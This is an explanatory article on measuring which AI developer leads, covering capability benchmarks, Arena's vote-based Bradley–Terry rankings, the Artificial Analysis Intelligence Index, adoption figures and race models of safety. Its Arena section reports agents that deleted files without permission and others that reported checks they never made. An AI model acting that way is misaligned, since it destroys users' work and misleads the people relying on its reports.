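# Which AI developer leads? Benchmarks, user votes, revenue and adoption as measures of the frontier

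## What it can mean to lead in AI

About a dozen companies, most of them in the United States and China, compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Journalists, investors and governments regularly name one of them as the leader, but they often name different ones in the same week, mostly because they use different measures. Some go by test scores, others by users' votes, revenue, or numbers of users or downloads. A company can rank first on one of these measures and not appear on another.

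### Frontier models and their developers

Large AI models are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts during training on enormous amounts of text and other data. These models can write, answer questions and produce code, and they can increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. The frontier consists of the most capable AI models at a given date, and a frontier model is one of them. Models drop out of this group quickly. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis counted four new Google models in seven weeks.

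Legislators need a definition they can check, and California's chose one based on computing power. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including any later rounds, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Computing power is an imperfect measure of capability, and a fixed threshold does not rise as the frontier advances. The Act partly anticipates this problem by requiring a state department to review the definition every year, starting by January 2027.

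Developers, meaning companies that train their own large models, keep some of their frontier models in-house and offer others only to selected users. The public frontier includes only the models that outsiders can use, though the boundary is sometimes blurred. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in one prominent ranking in October 2026 while Google was still offering it only to selected users, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

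Ten developers account for most of what follows.

| Developer | Country | Main models | Access to the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude | Closed |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT, the models behind ChatGPT | Mostly closed |
| Google | United States | Gemini, Gemma | Gemini closed, Gemma open-weight |
| Meta | United States | Muse, earlier Llama | Some closed, some open-weight |
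| xAI | United States | Grok | Mostly closed |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | Mostly open-weight |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek | Open-weight |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi | Open-weight |
| Z.ai (also Zhipu AI) | China | GLM | Open-weight |
| Mistral AI | France | Mistral | Some closed, some open-weight |

### How models reach users

A closed model runs only on computers that its developer controls or rents. Most people use it through an app such as ChatGPT, either free or by subscription. Other companies usually use it through an API, a paid interface that lets their own software send requests to the model and receive answers. Developers charge for API use by the token, a unit of text equal to about three-quarters of an English word. Google released Gemini 4 Neon in both its app and its API at the same time in November 2026. The model replaced an older one in the Gemini app, and businesses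 could use it through the API for $3 per million input tokens (Constantin, 2026, *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*).

Output tokens cost more than input tokens. OpenAI charges $8 per million tokens that its GPT-6.2 Astra reads and $40 per million that it writes. At those prices, reading a 100,000-word book (about 133,000 tokens) would cost a little over a dollar, and writing a 1,000-word summary would cost about five cents. Agents use far more tokens, because they read files, try things out and reconsider over many steps.

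An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Users need suitable hardware, which they can own or rent, but pay the developer nothing per token. They can also fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) and publish the result as a new model. Hosting companies offer many open-weight models through their own APIs, so a business may use a Chinese model without dealing with its developer. This makes the use of open-weight models hard to measure. Closed developers can count their users and tokens, but open-weight developers mostly see downloads, which don't show whether anyone went on to use the model.

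### Benchmarks and saturation

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. FrontierCode 2.0, for example, consists of 132 programming tasks in real software projects, and a model passes a task if a maintainer of the project would accept its change. The company Cognition owns FrontierCode 2.0 and keeps its tasks private so that developers cannot train on them, which makes it a held-out benchmark. With a public benchmark, it is hard to tell whether a high score reflects ability or training data that included the questions or close copies of them.

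Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that the best models score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from its ranking in September 2026 for this reason. A month later the firm adopted a physics benchmark of 70 research-level questions and immediately discarded 30 of them, because seven frontier models had solved those 30 in all five of their attempts. When it announced the change, Artificial Analysis explained that only the remaining 40 could still distinguish the leading models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026 by researchers at METR, an independent evaluator, reports that the abilities that matter most for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

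No single benchmark covers everything a model can do, so several organisations combine many benchmarks into a capability index, which gives each model a single score. Others ask users to vote between two models' answers.

### Three senses of leading

People who call a company the leader in AI may mean that it has the most capable model, that it leads the market in revenue or users, or that programmers and companies most often adapt its models into their own products. In late 2026 a different company led in each of these three senses.

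On 17 November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on its capability index and OpenAI's newly released GPT-6.2 Astra second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Even leading in capability depends on the choice of test. Nine days later, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on a new benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which has 206 tasks from eleven fields such as chip design, law and biology.

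OpenAI had the largest audience. About 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT every week at the start of December 2026, and the service had passed 100 million paying subscribers, or roughly one in twelve weekly users, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). The developer with the most users may not have the most revenue, because a developer that sells mainly to businesses through its API can earn a great deal from comparatively few customers.

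Others built on Alibaba's models most often. Its Qwen family passed three billion downloads in August 2026, and by the company's count others had built more than 300,000 models from it (Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026)). Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, counted about 2.05 billion Qwen downloads on its own site in 2026, against 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's (Wang's *Alibabas Qwen wird zum weltweit meistheruntergeladenen offenen KI-Modell* (2026)). Anthropic does not appear in such comparisons because it releases no weights.

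The model that people most often build on need not be the strongest of its kind. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October 2026, DeepSeek and Z.ai had the highest-scoring models with released weights, at 32 points each, while Anthropic's leading model scored 58. Someone adapting a model for a phone or a narrow business task may care more about its size, its price and the tools around it than about a few more points on a physics test.

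### Leading and caution

Who leads in AI matters for safety. Many researchers fear that a very capable AI system could cause a catastrophe, for example by escaping human control, and that competition gives developers a reason to neglect precautions. If companies take the lead by neglecting precautions, the most powerful systems will come from the companies least fit to handle them.

The classic formal version is a short paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first truly powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score in the race is

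score = c − s,

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. With probability s the winner's project succeeds, and with probability 1 − s it ends in disaster. Take a strong team with capability 0.8 that keeps its safety at 0.6, and a weaker team with capability 0.5 that lets its safety fall to 0.1. The strong team scores 0.2 and the weak team 0.4. The weak team wins, and its AI has a nine-in-ten chance of disaster.

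This arithmetic, which underlies the common prediction that the winner is whoever skimps on precautions, leaves out how the strong team in the example would respond. Armstrong and colleagues went on to work out the Nash equilibrium, in which no team gains by changing its choice alone. The result depends on what the teams know and on their enmity, e, which runs from 0, when a team does not mind a rival's success, to 1, when it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

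If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, enmity is at its maximum and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, two teams will each choose a safety level of one half. Five teams will each choose one fifth, which raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 percent. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', stronger teams choose more safety than weaker ones, and the strongest always wins. With two teams and maximal enmity, each sets its safety at half its capability, so the strong team from the example would choose 0.4 and the weak one 0.25. The strong team wins and is the more careful of the two, but its AI still has a 60 percent chance of disaster.

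Armstrong and colleagues' model supports a narrower claim than the slogan. A team gains ground if it cuts precautions while its rivals keep theirs, and the race leads every team to take fewer precautions, but the winner may well be the most cautious team. Finding that the leading developer also had the best safety record would not refute the model.

Their model suggests that rankings can make a close race more dangerous. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team again wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity between teams. At maximal enmity, a team that is 0.3 ahead keeps its safety level at 0.3, and a team that is 0.05 ahead lets it drop to 0.05. But when enmity is low and the technology rewards cutting corners, the race can be safer if all capabilities are public than if each team knows only its own. A public leaderboard provides only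 loosely similar information, because it shows how good the finished models are and leaves out what each developer has in progress.

In a more recent model, from the economist Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), developers compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe, so each gains from speed but bears only part of the added danger. Three racing developers get through the most dangerous stretch of AI progress in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule on research effort. Most of the difference in risk comes from the contest for the prize, and one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them. These figures describe a scenario in which Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on research, which makes the speed of the race an input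 to the calculation. Gan's developers race to lead the market, whereas the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' older model race to have the most capable system.

On the opposing view, careful work makes better products, and better products sell. Race models rest on the contrary assumption. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams that follow safety procedures pay a cost and move more slowly than teams that ignore them. Critics doubt that safety and product quality can be separated so neatly. In *ai arms race*, a forum discussion of the Armstrong model, one participant argued that teams would have to be safe in at least some respects "to be effective in the real world". The way developers train models supports this, because some safety work is hard to separate from work on the product. After learning from raw text, a model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it practises and receives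 rewards for good results. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn in this stage to write code and solve science problems, and also to be honest and harmless.

A careless developer may also lose its customers. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds this possibility to a race model: teams divide the market's benefits in proportion to their speed, but if a team is found to be careless, nobody adopts its product. For example, a careless team that works one and a half times as fast as a careful rival collects 60 percent of the benefits if it isn't caught, whereas two careful teams would move at the same speed and split the benefits equally. With a one-in-six chance of exposure, the careless team's expected share falls to 50 percent, the same as if it had been careful.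 Above that chance, carelessness loses money unless precautions are expensive.

Much therefore depends on who the carelessness harms. A model that invents facts or deletes a customer's files hurts the buyer, who can go elsewhere. Precautions against a rare catastrophe protect everyone, including people who never paid for the product, so buyers have little reason to reward them. The racing view is therefore strongest for catastrophic risks, and the opposing view for everyday safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in 2026, describes a further risk that exists even if nobody wins the race. Under the "unilateralist's curse", when several actors can each take a dangerous step alone, the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for all.

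Testing either view requires a measure of leading and a measure of caution. The usual measure of caution is a safety grade, which an outside panel gives a developer for its safety practices. Neither measure is neutral. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on limits to AI progress, based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned of drawbacks in using loss as a limit. A developer could improve its models a good deal through reinforcement learning without changing their pretraining loss.

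Even with good measures, a match between low safety grades and high rankings would not show which came first. In an experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers played a simplified race in which they could choose safe or unsafe development, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Volunteers in a game are very different from companies with boards, regulators and customers. But if developers behave the same way, the least cautious ones at any moment may be those trying to catch up, and a developer may weaken its precautions because it has lost ground.

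## Arena: ranking models by users' votes

The most popular ranking of AI models in 2024 and 2025 was Arena, a website where members of the public compare two AI answers and vote for the better one. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It was later renamed LMArena, then Arena in 2026. Its text-chat ranking of 22 November 2026 covered 427 models and drew on 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026).

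### From votes to scores

A user types a prompt, anything from a request for a joke to a programming problem, and Arena shows answers from two unnamed models side by side. The user picks one answer or calls a tie, and the site then reveals which models wrote them. Votes cast after the reveal don't count, according to Zhang's *LMArena*, a company profile from the investment firm Contrary. Arena also discards votes where an answer revealed which model wrote it, and since September 2025 it has filtered out users whose choices look arbitrary, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

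A simple win rate would make a poor score, because it depends on which opponents a model happened to meet. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a positive strength, π. The probability that voters prefer model A to model B is

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B).

A model with a strength of 3 should beat a model with a strength of 1 in three votes out of four. A computer searches for the strengths that best fit all the votes at once. Two models can be compared even if they have never been matched against each other, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

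Arena then converts the strengths to a more familiar scale. It takes the base-10 logarithm of each strength, multiplies it by 400 and adds 1,000, which puts the results in the same range as Elo ratings in chess. If d is the gap between two models' scores, the formula becomes

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

If one model scores 100 points higher than another, voters should prefer it about 64 times in 100, because 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)) is about 0.64. A 20-point gap gives about 53 times in 100, and a 400-point gap gives about 91.

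Only the gaps in points between Arena scores matter. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, a technical note by Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil on Arena's own site, calls the scaling "purely cosmetic" because it leaves every prediction unchanged. It does change percentages, however. In a worked example from LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1,124 and a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scores 1,067, a gap of 57 points or about 5 percent. If 1,000 is subtracted from both scores, they become 124 and 67, and the gap becomes 85 percent. On either scale, voters are expected to prefer Gemini 58 times in 100. Stanford University's widely quoted 2.7 percent gap between the best American and Chinese models is this kind of percentage.

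### Style and uncertainty

Voters tend to reward long answers and neat formatting, such as headings, bullet points and bold type, even when the content is no better. Future AGI, a company that sells evaluation tools, lists both among the known biases of Arena's votes. Arena's remedy is style control, which adds a term for these features to the fit:

log-odds that A beats B = strength gap + w × style gap.

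The computer estimates the weight w and the models' strengths together from the votes. Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes longer answers and wins 56 percent of the votes between them. The plain fit puts it 42 points ahead. If longer answers win at that rate across the whole site, the style-controlled fit attributes the 42 points to length and scores the models as equal.

Style control assumes that length and layout are not part of an answer's quality, but a reader who finds a well-organised answer easier to use may disagree. It also doesn't correct for a flattering tone. In August 2025, Arena turned style control off by default in its ranking of search tools, having noticed that style affects votes on search answers differently.

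In May 2026 Arena used the same technique to correct for two other biases, adding a term to the fit for each. It had begun to turn a tenth of its one-to-one chats into comparisons partway through. It found that voters in those comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same developer as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat.

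Each score comes with a 95 percent confidence interval, which narrows as votes accumulate. Since November 2025 Arena has also published a rank spread, the range of ranks that the intervals allow. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the lower end of its own.

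LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2026), dated 9 January, placed an OpenAI model second with 1,481 points, plus or minus 17, but its rank could have been anywhere from second to fifth. The Anthropic model in first place scored 1,511, plus or minus 10, so its whole interval was above the OpenAI model's, which ran from 1,464 to 1,498. The next three models scored 1,479, 1,468 and 1,455, and their intervals all reached above 1,464, so they could also have been ahead. The OpenAI model's interval was wide because it had only 1,647 votes. Google's model in fourth place had 11,612 votes and an interval of plus or minus 8.

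### Separate boards and their leaders

Arena publishes about twenty leaderboards. On the web development leaderboard, users ask for a website or a small app, try the two versions that the models build, and vote. Other leaderboards cover search, images, video and documents. The text leaderboard has subdivisions, including an "Expert" ranking that uses only the hardest 5.5 percent of prompts.

The agent boards, which Arena added in June 2026, use outcomes from users' sessions instead of pairwise votes. Arena randomly assigns a model to each session in which a user asks an agent to do a job, then records whether the user marks the task as a success, whether praise outnumbers complaints, whether the agent acts on corrections, and how it handles failed commands. Because models are assigned at random, differences in these outcomes should reflect the models and not the kinds of users who would have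 chosen them.

Until 30 September 2026, Arena's score for acting on corrections measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made many mistakes had many chances to earn credit, and one that got things right the first time earned none. Arena changed the definition when it noticed that the newest models needed fewer corrections.

Google led the text board on 22 November 2026. Its Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1,527 and its Gemini 4 Argon 1,520, a gap at which voters should prefer Carbon 51 times in 100. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) shows that Anthropic led the agent board for coding on the same day. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was 107 points ahead of the next model. Those points don't come from votes between pairs, so the odds formula may not apply to them. The table gives the rank of each model's best-placed version.

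| Model | Developer | Text board | Coding agents | Median cost of a coding task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1st | 7th | $2.17 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 3rd | 4th | $4.55 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 5th | 2nd | $8.60 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 8th | 1st | $33.11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Below 15th or unlisted | 6th | $5.53 |

No OpenAI model was among the top fifteen on the text board, even though Artificial Analysis had ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second in the world that week. All fifteen were within 34 points of one another, so voters should prefer the first to the fifteenth only 55% of the time. On software prompts, Gemini 4 Carbon led by one point (Arena, 2026). The leading models may be too good for everyday chat to separate them, in which case the text board is also close to saturated.

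On Arena's (2026) web development leaderboard of 19 June, Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 1,654. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 1,593 and cost less than a tenth as much per token. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 later took first place in front-end coding.

### Llama 4 and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

In early April 2025, Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick entered the text board in second place. Users were puzzled because the model they could use seemed worse than several ranked below it. Meta had apparently entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", according to the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

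The two versions of Maverick performed very differently. In the *Arena-Rank* example, which uses votes that Arena released in July 2025, the experimental version still scored slightly higher than Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In November 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked 161st on the text board and Meta's public release of Maverick ranked 260th. The comparison is rough because the example leaves out style control, but a gap of about a hundred places seems large for formatting to explain.

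Weeks after the episode, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that it was part of a wider pattern. The paper disclosed that eight of its thirteen authors worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the board. The team analysed records of two million comparisons, or "battles", covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 battles from the live site to see which models developers were testing there under false names.

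They counted 27 unnamed Meta models on the text board in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Arena let developers test many variants in this way and published a score only for the model that a developer went on to release. The trouble is that measured scores are noisy, so the highest of several overstates the model behind it. If N variants are equally strong and have measured scores β₁ to β_N, then

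E[max(β₁, …, β_N)] > E[β_k] for every k,

where E stands for the average over many repetitions.

How much a developer gains depends on how widely the scores vary. Singh and colleagues simulated the process and gave two figures that are hard to reconcile: about 100 points from 10 variants in one place, and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had picked themselves. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expected that gain to disappear as new votes came in.

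If the variants are equally strong, the arithmetic supports Arena's position. A score with an interval of plus or minus 10 has a standard error of about 5 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best of 50 such variants would on average score 2.25 standard errors, or about 11 points, above their true strength. To gain 100 points from ten variants, a developer would need scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points. Noise alone doesn't produce that, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences between the variants, at least in voters' eyes. Still, a gain of 11 points would have lifted the model in eleventh place to fifth in November 2026.

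Singh and colleagues also ran the experiment on the real site. Two identical copies of a small Cohere model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Arena replied that the identical copies' intervals overlap, so the difference in their scores is within the expected noise. That is correct, but a developer with many entries can benefit from this noise, at least until new votes arrive.

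A second complaint was that some developers received far more data from Arena than others. When a model takes part in a battle through its developer's API, the developer receives the prompt and can see what Arena's users ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of all the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7 percent. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model was in as many as 34 percent of battles. The highest figure for a model from Reka, a small developer, was 3.3 percent. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to make the site better for users, and that open models accounted for 40.9 percent of battles by its own count. Much of the disagreement over open models comes from how they were classified. Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models, whose makers publish more than the weights,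 separately from open-weight ones, and their figures for the two groups add up to 38.6 percent.

Arena's prompts are valuable to developers because some of them recur. Of the prompts that Cohere received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January. To measure the possible gain, the researchers fine-tuned a Cohere model with seven billion parameters three times, with 0, 30 or 70 percent of the training examples coming from Arena. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users. The version without Arena data won 23.5 percent of the comparisons, the version with 30 percent won 42.7 percent, and the version with 70 percent won 49.9 percent. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, fell slightly, from 66.5 percent without Arena data to 64.4 and 65.9 percent with it.

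Many accounts of the paper reported the gain from 23.5 to 49.9 as a "112 percent" improvement. Arena pointed out that an AI judge, not human voters, decided the comparisons, and that the 500 prompts are fixed while the prompts on its site change. Both objections weaken the figure as an estimate of how many points a model would gain on the real leaderboard. Neither applies to the drop on MMLU, which suggests that the model had mainly learned one audience's preferences. It is unclear whether a frontier developer, with far more data of other kinds, would see a similar gain.

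Singh and colleagues found that Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its public list of retired models had only 47 names. Removing a model can distort the scores of those that remain, because the mix of prompts keeps changing. English prompts fell from over 80 percent of the total in April 2023 to just over half in January 2025. A retired model is not tested on the new prompts, but its old results still count towards its former opponents' scores. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, removing one model halfway through changed the ranking.

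### What has changed since 2025

Arena defended private testing in principle, arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model and that all developers could submit variants as long as Arena had the capacity. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. According to The Decoder, Arena also acknowledged that its support might vary between developers. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison objected that Arena had not addressed the central point, that a developer could enter dozens of models, publish the best score and quietly drop the rest.

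Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of any model tested anonymously before release as preliminary until enough new votes come in. It had first promised to do this only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. In December 2025 it published the code that computes its rankings, which now reweights votes to treat models with few battles fairly. It also keeps a public list of retired models.

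Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated on 30 April, sets out the current rules. A model qualifies for the board if the public can download it, reach it through an API or use it in a service such as the Gemini app. A developer may also launch a model on Arena first, but must release it publicly within two weeks and confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the public version. This closes the loophole that Meta used with Llama 4. Testing requires at least 1,000 votes, and once testing of a public model has begun, neither Arena nor the developer can stop it.

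The rules for unreleased models are looser. Any developer may test several variants under anonymous labels, see the results in private and withdraw a variant at any time. Arena also shares the conversations from these tests with the developer to help it improve its models. Singh and colleagues proposed limiting the number of variants, for instance to three at a time, and publishing every score, but Arena has done neither. The preliminary mark is therefore the main protection against picking the luckiest variant. New votes correct a lucky score, but they don't correct the score of a variant that a developer has tuned to Arena's voters.

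### Who pays for Arena

As an academic project, Arena depended on volunteers, university funds and sponsors. Zhang reports that it became a company in April 2025 and raised $100 million the next month. Arena has since raised another $150 million in a round led by the investment firm Felicis and the University of California's investment arm. On 29 June 2026 Arena announced that its annualized revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, had reached $100 million within eight months.

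The developers that Arena ranks are also its customers. Zhang names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, which use the site for publicity and to test unreleased models confidentially. Sacra, an investment research firm, says Arena sells an evaluation service alongside its public rankings, and ranks released models by the same method whether or not their developer is a customer. Sacra argues that the service would lose its value if developers believed that rankings were for sale.

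That gives Arena a strong reason not to sell places on the board, but much less reason to limit private testing, which is close to what developers are paying for. A cap of three variants would restrict Arena's best customers most.

### What a vote records

Arena's voters choose their own prompts and pick the answer they prefer from two. This links the ranking to what people want from a chatbot in a way that no fixed benchmark does. However, the voters are not a random sample. Singh and colleagues note that Arena's users lean towards software developers, and that one released set of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. At the time of their study, the site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which ruled out long documents.

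Voters can reward a confident mistake if they don't notice it. In July 2026 Arena published a ranking that gives accuracy a weight of 25 percent and voters' preferences 75 percent, after checking more than two million factual claims from about 170,000 battles. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that this ranking is an optional setting, so by default visitors see one based on preferences alone. Voters can also miss errors in software. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* notes that the web development board shows users apps even when they contain errors. A user who tries an app for a minute may find a broken button but is unlikely to find a security flaw.

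AI judges could check answers more thoroughly than most voters, but a September 2026 study by Arena found that they prefer their own answers 70 percent more often than people do.

Votes on single answers also reveal little about how well models handle long tasks, which is why Arena built the agent boards. Those rankings still depend in part on what users notice. When Arena examined 90,000 agent sessions in October 2026, it found that some agents had deleted files without permission and others had reported checks they never made. A user who believes a false report will probably mark the task as a success.

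## The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index: a weighted average of tests

Formal tests can catch mistakes that Arena's voters overlook. Artificial Analysis runs nine of them on the major models and combines the results into its Intelligence Index, which is scored from 0 to 100. The current version, 5.0.1, dates from November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* groups the tests into four categories, each worth a quarter of the total.

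| Category | Test | Weight | What the model has to do | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Produce documents for 91 tasks in long business projects | AI judges |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Carry out 657 jobs in simulated office software | Automatic checks |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | Complete 100 tasks based on long professional documents | AI judge with a checklist |
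| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Make 132 changes to real software projects | Automatic tests and an AI judge |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Complete 66 computing tasks by typing commands | Automatic tests |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Carry out 70 research tasks by typing commands | Automatic tests |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Solve 40 research-level physics problems | Grading server |
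| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Answer 3,000 factual questions without guessing | AI grader |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answer 1,000 expert-level exam questions | AI grader |

Artificial Analysis converts each test result to a number s between 0 and 1, multiplies it by the test's weight w, and adds up the products:

index = 100 × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₉s₉).

Raschka (2026), who keeps a public gallery of model designs, calculated the four category scores for Mistral Large 4, the leading model from the French developer Mistral. It scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge. These average about 26, which matches its official total. The knowledge work score would be more useful than the total to someone choosing a model to draft business documents.

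### Who sets the weights

Artificial Analysis alone decides which tests to include and how much each one counts. It says the mix reflects how people use AI today, but weighting the four parts equally is a judgement. Few businesses need research-level physics, and a law firm would choose other weights. The tests are also mostly text-based and in English.

Part of the index rewards caution. In AutomationBench-AA, a model that breaks any of a task's guardrails scores zero on that task, however much of it the model finished. Another 5 percent of the index depends on how rarely a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra guessed in 51 percent of such cases and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 92 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). That improvement accounts for about two points of Astra's six-point gain on the index.

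Like Arena, Artificial Analysis sells services to companies it ranks. A brochure from Artificial Analysis (2025) offered AI developers and other businesses subscriptions from $3,000 a quarter and support for model launches. The firm also tested Claude Fable 5.1 for Anthropic before its release, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026). Advance testing gives a developer less room to pick a lucky score on the index than on Arena, because the tasks are fixed and the firm repeats many of them several times. The firm also doubled the weight of held-out benchmarks in the index to 40 percent in early September 2026 and raised it to 60 percent in October.

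### AI models as judges

Unlike a physics problem, a report for a company's board has no right answer, so AA-Briefcase uses AI judges. For some checks, a judge marks each requirement on a list as passed or failed. For others, a judge compares two models' submissions for the same task and picks the one with the better analysis or the more professional presentation.

Artificial Analysis turns all these results into an Elo-style score. It uses Crowd-BT, a variant of the Bradley–Terry model behind Arena's rankings that also allows for differences in the quality of the judges. The scale starts from GPT-5.5 at medium effort, which the firm fixes at 1,000 points. An Elo-style score has no natural maximum, so the firm then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

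s = clamp((Elo − 500) / 2000).

Clamping sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 1,700 on AA-Briefcase, which gives (1,700 − 500) / 2,000 = 0.6. The test has a weight of 15 percent, so it contributes 9 points to Neon's index. Another 100 Elo points would add 0.75 index points.

The number 2,000 in this formula is a second, less visible weight. If Artificial Analysis had chosen 1,000 instead, every Elo point between 500 and 1,500 would count double. The firm also freezes a model's Elo when the model joins the index, and Raschka points out that the Elo on the model's own page can later differ from the frozen one.

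For the checklists, the judges are Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For comparisons between two submissions, they are Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The system draws one judge from the panel for each decision, so a model isn't always judged by one from its own family. This makes grading fairer among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which supply all six judges, but it doesn't help developers with no judge on either panel, such as Meta, Moonshot AI and Mistral. If AI judges favour their own family's work, as Arena's study of self-preference suggests, those developers are at a small disadvantage. But a bias of 50 Elo points would lower a model's index score by less than half a point, so it could hardly explain a large gap.

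AI graders do simpler work on other tests. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna decides whether a free-form answer to an HLE-Diamond question matches the official one. At least 60 percent of the index, by weight, comes from tests that use an AI grader. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that scores rose slightly and the order stayed much the same when it replaced several graders and the data for one test in August 2026. Claude Opus 5 rose from 61 in July to 63.

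### How a change of weights can reverse the order

Weights matter most when models have different strengths. The two models in this table are invented, and their category scores never change.

| Invented model | Knowledge work | Coding | Science | General | Index with coding at 25% | Index with coding at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 60 | 50 | 64 | 62 | 59.0 | 57.2 |
| Model Q | 55 | 66 | 54 | 57 | 58.0 | 59.6 |

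With equal weights, P leads by one point. If coding counts for 40 percent and the other categories for 20 percent each, P's index becomes 0.4 × 50 + 0.2 × (60 + 64 + 62) = 57.2. Q's becomes 0.4 × 66 + 0.2 × (55 + 54 + 57) = 59.6, and Q leads by 2.4 points. Q takes the lead when the coding weight passes about 29 percent.

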